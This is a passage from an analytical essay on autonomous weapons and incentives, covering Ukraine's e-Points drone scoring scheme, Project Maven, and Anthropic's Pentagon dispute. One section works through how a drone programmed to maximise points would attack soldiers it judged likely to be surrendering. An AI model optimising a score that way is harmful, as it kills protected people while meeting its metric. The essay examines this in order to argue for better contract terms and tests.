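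A log also becomes public only if someone releases it. Engineers could make a weapon alert an outside inspector whenever it killed someone who had no visible weapon, but the army would have to agree to this beforehand. Otherwise someone has to take the risk of leaking the evidence. Daniel Hale, a former American intelligence analyst, leaked documents about drone killings, and in July 2021 a court sentenced him to 45 months in prison. The Kabul strike took place a month later, and nobody was even demoted for it.

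Armies that used autonomous weapons would still have potential whistleblowers, because people would choose settings, read test results and approve deployments. The officers who spoke about Lavender and Minab did this kind of work. People in these jobs could tell journalists about hurried approvals, known error rates and neglected databases. But someone at a desk usually knows about a policy, while Thompson knew about a particular girl he had marked with smoke so that someone would help her.

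## What soldiers and engineers each stand to gain or lose

It is hard to test the critics' claim that engineers have less reason than soldiers to care whether a weapon spares anyone, because both groups are varied. A soldier may be a rifleman in a trench, a drone pilot in a cellar several kilometres away or a general at headquarters. "Engineer" here covers the programmer, the programmer's employer and the procurement office that decides what to buy.

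| | Soldiers | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death or capture | High for riflemen, considerable for drone pilots near the front, low for most generals | Low, except where the enemy bombs factories |
| Fear of reprisal | Strong for anyone the enemy might capture | Almost none |
| Criminal exposure | Greatest for whoever fires or gives the order | Small, unless they meant the weapon to commit crimes |
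| Sight of the victim | Riflemen and drone pilots see him; generals mostly see figures | Programmers may see recordings; companies and buyers see test results |
| Pay and promotion | Army pay, sometimes with bonuses; superiors decide promotions | Salaries, shares and new contracts |
| What counts as success | Staying alive, and taking or holding ground | Passing the buyer's tests on time and within budget |
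| Freedom to refuse | They must refuse clearly unlawful orders and can go to prison for refusing lawful ones | Programmers can resign; companies can turn down work and lose the income |

In most rows, a general has more in common with a company director than with a rifleman. Neither is likely to die in the fighting, and both learn about the dead mainly from casualty figures. When an army replaces riflemen with robots, decisions therefore move from people near the enemy to people far away, some of whom are military officers.

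A rifleman who fears a trick has a reason to shoot a man with his hands up, while a programmer in an office faces no such danger. But the rifleman may also have to surrender one day and depend on the enemy's mercy, which few engineers will ever have to do.

Drone pilots are in more danger than their distance from the target suggests, because Russia and Ukraine hunt each other's pilots and Russian troops have executed some they captured. Engineers seldom face such danger, although Russia has bombed Ukrainian drone factories. They also face little risk of prosecution, because prosecutors would have to prove intent and knowledge, and the contractor defence may protect an American manufacturer from lawsuits.

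Soldiers and engineers also have different measures of success. A soldier sent to clear a trench has succeeded if the men in it give up, while an engineer has succeeded if the product does what the contract measures. If the contract sets a hit rate and a delivery date but no target for recognising surrender, a programmer who spends a month on recognising raised hands has delayed the product without improving it by the buyer's standard.

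### Ukraine's points

Ukraine awards its drone units points for their strikes under the Army of Drones Bonus scheme, usually called e-Points. Units upload videos of the strikes, analysts in Kyiv check them and award the points, and the units exchange these for drones and other equipment in an online shop, Brave1 Market. Mykhailo Fedorov, now the defence minister, devised the scheme partly to send equipment to the units that use it best. By mid-2025, he said 90–95% of fighting units were taking part, according to the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*.

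The point values keep changing. Killing a Russian soldier earned a unit 2 points at first and 6 from October 2024, according to Firstpost's *How Ukraine rewards troops engaged in war* (2025), citing The New York Times. Firstpost dates the next doubling, to 12, to May 2025. But the BBC still reported 6 points that summer, and the Ukrainian government's account, Digital State's *Drone Bonus Program*, dates the doubling to September. Officials wanted units to concentrate on infantry because Russia had begun attacking with a few men on foot and keeping its armour back.

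No complete current table appears to be public. The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* reported in May 2026 that the values are classified. The fullest recent list is in Cleave (2026), a January Telegraph article about three successful drone units.

| Result | Points |
|---|---|
| Wounding a soldier | 8 |
| Killing a soldier | 12 |
| Hitting a drone operator | 25 |
| Destroying a tank | 40 |
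| Destroying a multiple rocket launcher | 50 |
| Capturing a soldier with a drone | 120 |

In the latest known change, the defence ministry said on 4 December 2026 that units would earn five times as many points for shooting down a jet-powered attack drone as for a propeller-driven one (Laichter, 2026, *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*).

By mid-2025, Ukraine already rewarded a capture as highly as ten kills because, according to the BBC, it can exchange a prisoner for one of its own people. The government used the same reasoning when it added cash rewards for captures in June 2026. Deputy defence minister Mstyslav Banik said that taking prisoners is among the most dangerous things a soldier does and that prisoners help Ukraine negotiate for its own captives, according to NV's *Ukrainian troops to get $2,200 bonuses for capturing enemy soldiers*.

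Officials can therefore set a value on an enemy soldier's life, as ransom once did for knights. That value depends on prisoner exchanges. If Russia stopped exchanging prisoners, or Ukraine already held more than it could exchange, officials would have less reason to reward capture.

The cash rewards work differently from the points. Soldiers who take a prisoner share 100,000 hryvnias (about $2,225), while a kill in small-arms or hand-to-hand fighting earns 15,000 if there is video of it, as Euromaidan Press explains in *Ukraine offers cash rewards for capturing Russian soldiers and close-combat kills*. Five captors would get 20,000 each, and seven would get about 14,300. If one soldier can collect the whole bonus for a kill, one of those seven could have earned more by shooting the man before he gave up. The army gains far more from a prisoner than from a kill, but the soldiers who take the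 risk may earn little extra for a capture.

### What the points leave out

Ukraine awards points for captures, but a crew that lets an unarmed, wounded man crawl away earns none. A kill earns four more points than a wounding, and public accounts don't establish whether a unit can collect the difference by hitting the same man again. If it can, the scheme rewards attacking someone who may already be hors de combat.

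In April 2026 a drone from Ukraine's Spartan Brigade closed in on a Russian soldier who noticed it only when it was almost on top of him. He threw up his hands and started to run, and the drone killed him. The brigade submitted the video for points, which is how The Washington Post came to describe it. The man may have been panicking rather than surrendering, and he may have lost the law's protection by running. The pilot may also have had no time to turn the drone away. Still, the points scheme reviews thousands of videos a day, so it would be a good place to check whether the soldier was surrendering, but the Post mentions no such check. Two supporting videos are supposed to confirm each hit, so the evidence would often exist.

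It is hard to tell how much the points affect what soldiers do. Fedorov told the BBC that motivation visibly changes when officials change the point values. A commander in the Achilles regiment told The New York Times that his men go where the army needs them and don't chase points. Dymytro, a soldier, complained to the BBC that units waste time claiming each other's hits and attack already disabled vehicles to score again. If he is right, at least some crews respond to the score even when doing so serves no military purpose.

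Captures remain rare even though a prisoner earns ten times as many points as a kill. Fedorov said more than 100 Russians surrendered after encounters with drone units in the winter of 2026, which would be worth about 12,000 points. Cleave reports that Ukraine killed or wounded 33,000 Russian troops in December 2025 alone, which would earn at least 264,000. One reason may be that captures take time. In July 2026, 24 Kanal reported, the 425th assault regiment used a drone with a loudspeaker to persuade three Russians near Pokrovsk to follow it into captivity, an operation that took two days. Three prisoners are worth 360 points, the same as 30 kills, so a busy crew could earn more by attacking.

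Russia also rewards results, offering soldiers $2,400 for destroying a helicopter and $12,000 for capturing a Leopard tank, according to Firstpost. Beehner and Poltorakov argue in *How the Gamification of the Battlefield Is Reshaping War* (2026) that Russia's financial incentives have corroded military discipline, and they judge Ukraine's scheme more favourably. Poltorakov is a Ukrainian major. The contrast is also less sharp than they suggest, because some Ukrainian drone operators receive money for destroyed equipment too, according to a battalion commander in ArmyInform's *There are rewards in E-Points and monetary ones* (2026).

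### An engineer with the same score

Ukrainian manufacturers already compete on points. Units choose what to buy, and a company whose drones have earned many points is likely to get more orders, according to Euromaidan Press' *20,000 confirmed hits make General Cherry Ukraine’s top FPV drone maker*. In January 2026 Fedorov and President Zelensky honoured the manufacturers "whose products destroyed the largest number of Russians", in Fedorov's words, quoted in ArmyInform's *Nearly 820,000 Targets Hit and 240,000 Russians Eliminated* (2026). These companies' engineers are thus closer to the fighting than the critics assume. They learn quickly whether their drones hit, but they learn very little from the ranking about whom the drones spared.

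Suppose an engineer programs an autonomous drone to earn as many points as possible. It finds a soldier who may be surrendering. To keep the sums simple, assume that an attack always kills him and earns 12 points. If the drone holds its fire and he really is surrendering, there is a probability *q* that troops can collect him, which earns 120. If he is not surrendering, holding fire earns nothing. Let *s* be the software's estimate of the probability that he is surrendering. Holding fire then earns 120*qs* points on average, so the drone should do it only if

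120*qs* > 12, or *s* > 0.1/*q*.

With troops nearby, *q* might be 0.5. The drone would then spare anyone it rated more than 20% likely to be surrendering, and would probably spare more people than a frightened rifleman would. In open country with nobody near enough to collect a prisoner, *q* might be 0.05. Holding fire would then earn at most 6 points, so the drone would attack a man even if it calculated a 100% chance that he had surrendered, although nobody had written an instruction to kill prisoners.

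A human pilot with the same table of points also knows that killing a man who has surrendered is murder. The software optimises only what its designers include. They could change the score so that killing a surrendering soldier earned nothing and cost *P* points. The drone would then hold fire whenever

*s* > 12/(12 + 120*q* + *P*).

With *q* at 0.05, the threshold would be 67% without a penalty and 10% with a penalty of 102 points. That is a large improvement, but enough points could still justify an unlawful killing. It would be better to forbid attacks whenever *s* is above a fixed limit and use the score only to choose among the remaining attacks. Someone would still have to set the limit, and an army that paid its suppliers for hits would be tempted to set it high.

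The score may also shape weapons indirectly. Officials say they are using the scheme's verified strike data to train AI models, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026). Units submit videos of results that earn points, so a pilot who saw a man drop his rifle and flew on has no reason to submit anything. The data therefore probably contains many attacks and very few decisions not to attack. A model trained on it would have few examples of restraint to learn from, unless engineers added some from elsewhere.

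### What killing does to drone crews

A soldier may also lose his peace of mind after killing someone. Psychologists use the term moral injury for the lasting harm that people suffer after they do, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their deepest moral beliefs. Brandon Bryant, who operated cameras and targeting lasers on American Predator drones, told *GQ* in 2013 that he had watched a man bleed to death on an infrared screen until his body was the same colour as the ground. When Bryant left the Air Force, his squadron gave him a sheet showing that the missions he had taken part in had killed 1,626 people.

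Bryant may not be typical. Wayne Chappelle and colleagues surveyed 1,084 American drone operators for *An Analysis of Post-Traumatic Stress Symptoms in United States Air Force Drone Operators* (2014) and found that 4.3% had symptoms severe enough to suggest post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with estimates of 10–18% for troops returning from deployments. In 2013 Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared the medical records of American drone pilots with those of pilots of crewed aircraft. After adjusting for differences such as age and earlier deployments, they found that drone pilots were not significantly more likely to have a mental-health diagnosis.

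Neither study measured moral injury itself. Someone can feel deep shame without the flashbacks and constant alertness of post-traumatic stress, and pilots may hide symptoms that could stop them from flying. Shira Maguen and colleagues came closer to doing so in a 2010 study of American soldiers back from Iraq. Those who had killed, or felt responsible for a killing, had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, even after the researchers accounted for how much combat each soldier had seen.

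Autonomous weapons could benefit crews by sparing them the psychological burden of killing. But a pilot who expects to live with what he has done has a reason to check the target again, and autonomous weapons could remove that reason. The evidence doesn't establish how often it changes a decision, and that expectation did not stop Russian drone pilots from hunting civilians in Kherson.

Engineers can suffer in the same way, though perhaps much later. Mikhail Kalashnikov, who designed the Soviet assault rifle, used to say that he slept well and that politicians were to blame for how people used it. Shortly before he died in 2013, when factories had been making the rifle for more than sixty years, he wrote to the head of the Russian Orthodox Church that his spiritual pain was unbearable, and asked whether he was to blame for the deaths.

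### What officers and AI professionals think

The surveys do not show that officers distrust autonomous weapons and engineers welcome them. One might expect that pattern if the two groups' incentives differed as much as the critics suggest.

Jai Galliott and Austin Wyatt surveyed nearly 1,000 Australian officer cadets for *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020) and found that most were unwilling to deploy alongside fully autonomous weapons. Cadets have rarely seen combat, but the American officer Paul Lushenko surveyed more senior officers at two US war colleges. In *AI and the Future of Warfare* (2023), he reported what he called a trust paradox, in which officers supported adopting AI-enabled weapons that they did not trust. They may have feared that rivals would adopt the weapons first. If so, their support is poor evidence that they think the weapons will behave well.

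AI researchers seem at least as wary. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, reports a survey of 524 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. They overwhelmingly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons but objected much less to other military uses of AI, especially logistics. Catherine Aiken, Rebecca Kagan and Michael Page surveyed 160 AI professionals in the United States for a 2020 Georgetown University study. Most were positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded projects, and they were more willing to work on humanitarian projects than on battlefield ones.

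These surveys asked different questions, so nobody can use them to rank the two groups. They are also old by the standards of AI, and all but Lushenko's predate the full-scale war in Ukraine, which may have changed many minds. Most respondents were not weapons engineers. People who strongly object to killing are unlikely to work for a company that makes armed drones, so weapons engineers probably object less than the average member of their profession. The same is true of armies, since convinced pacifists seldom enlist.

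### Google and Project Maven

In 2018 Google was supplying software to Project Maven, then a Pentagon programme for picking out people and vehicles in drone video. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, arguing that Google "should not be in the business of war". They worried that the technology could help kill people, and that the work would damage the company's reputation and its ability to recruit. About a dozen resigned.

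Google replied that the software was for non-offensive uses. Robert Work, who had set up Maven as deputy secretary of defense, argued that the employees had overlooked the lives it might save, including those of American soldiers and their allies. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

A private who objected to the same war could not have signed such a letter and expected his general to withdraw. Google's employees had this power because their skills were scarce and the contract was a small part of the company's income. But other companies took over the work, and Maven grew into the system that now proposes targets to American officers.

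Google's pledge not to pursue certain applications of AI, including weapons, lasted less than seven years. The company removed it in February 2025. Two executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, cited the global competition for leadership in AI and wrote that democracies should lead its development. By then Google had also dismissed dozens of workers who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government. A company's refusal to build a weapon therefore depends on its commercial interests, which may change quickly.

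### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first company to put a leading AI model on classified government networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. But it insisted that nobody use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses. When talks failed in February 2026, President Trump and Hegseth announced that they would exclude the company. In March the Pentagon formally designated it a "supply chain risk", a label it normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries.

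Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the military should use Claude only for what it can "reliably and responsibly do". In *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails*, Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues note that Anthropic's caution fits the long effort at the UN talks to keep human judgment in the use of force. But they consider the company's limits minimal, because the limits might allow Claude to help choose targets as long as a person formally approved each one.

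The Pentagon replied that existing law governs its operations and that a private company should not overrule the government on what is lawful. This argument has some merit, because voters did not choose Anthropic's executives and an officer in battle needs to know that his software will do what he expects. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later described the restrictions as much broader than two red lines. He said in November that the terms of service ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which quotes a television interview.

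Two courts then reached different results because they were applying different laws:

- On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, set aside one designation. The law behind it covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and she found that a supplier enforcing its contract terms in good faith was not one. She also ruled that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights by punishing it for its criticism. She wrote that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance", as Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance,’ and that’s illegal*.
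- On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. The law behind it refers to "any person" who may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks could count, whatever the motive. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges said they had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions".

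Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and that on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree. The court does not appear to have decided by early December, so the second designation still applied and contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work.

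Anthropic could afford to refuse. It says it lost billions of dollars in business, but it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Other American public bodies can still buy from it, and unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (1 December 2026) reported that Anthropic's cybersecurity model had become available on a government cloud service. A small drone manufacturer with one customer could not survive a similar dispute.

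OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Yet OpenAI says its contracts also forbid using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If the contracts do what the company claims, the Pentagon is willing to accept such a limit. OpenAI's wording may leave the Pentagon more freedom than Anthropic's did, or, as Judge Lin's ruling suggests, the dispute may have been as much about public criticism as about the limit itself.

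The September ruling matters to any engineer who wants a weapon to spare people. Seventeen former national security officials warned the court that no company can promise safe products if the Pentagon may blacklist companies over any safeguard it dislikes, as MeriTalk reports in *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. A manufacturer that trained a robot never to fire on people with raised hands might share that worry. It would have much less to fear if the army had written the safeguard into the contract, because the court was concerned that a supplier might block functions the Pentagon had paid for.

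### Changing what engineers are paid for

Soldiers and engineers differ most in the personal danger they face, and no policy will give programmers a soldier's fear of capture. Financial incentives and the definition of success are easier to change because the buyer controls both.

Liability could give companies a reason to worry about the people their weapons kill. A state could make a manufacturer pay if its robot shot a surrendering soldier in conditions for which the company had declared it reliable. This depends on someone finding out why the soldier died, and in the United States, Congress would first have to limit the contractor defence. The company would pass some of the cost on in its prices, which may be useful if it makes robots that fail in winter more expensive than reliable ones.

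Contracts take effect sooner, and Dorsey and colleagues recommend that they specify permitted and forbidden uses. They also recommend that states adapt their legal reviews of new weapons to AI. An army could also withhold the final payment until the robot's system for recognising surrender met a stated error rate, and pay less if the system got worse after an update. A programmer who spent a month improving how it recognises raised hands would then be doing work his employer needed. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence already awards extra points for innovative uses of unmanned systems, according to its *Updated e-Points system*, and could do the same for equipment that helps soldiers surrender safely.

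A common test standard would also keep a careful company from losing orders to a careless one that delivers sooner, because every supplier would have to pass the same test of surrender recognition. Government lawyers in the Anthropic case argued that AI models are so enormous and opaque that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. They meant this as a reason to distrust the supplier, but it is also a reason to test what a weapon does before using it near people.

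All of these measures work only if the buyer cares about the result. A general who wants enemy soldiers to give up can require robots to accept surrender as part of the specification, but one who doesn't can omit the requirement or set a pass mark that any robot would reach. Generals have more reason to include it if their own soldiers could still be captured.
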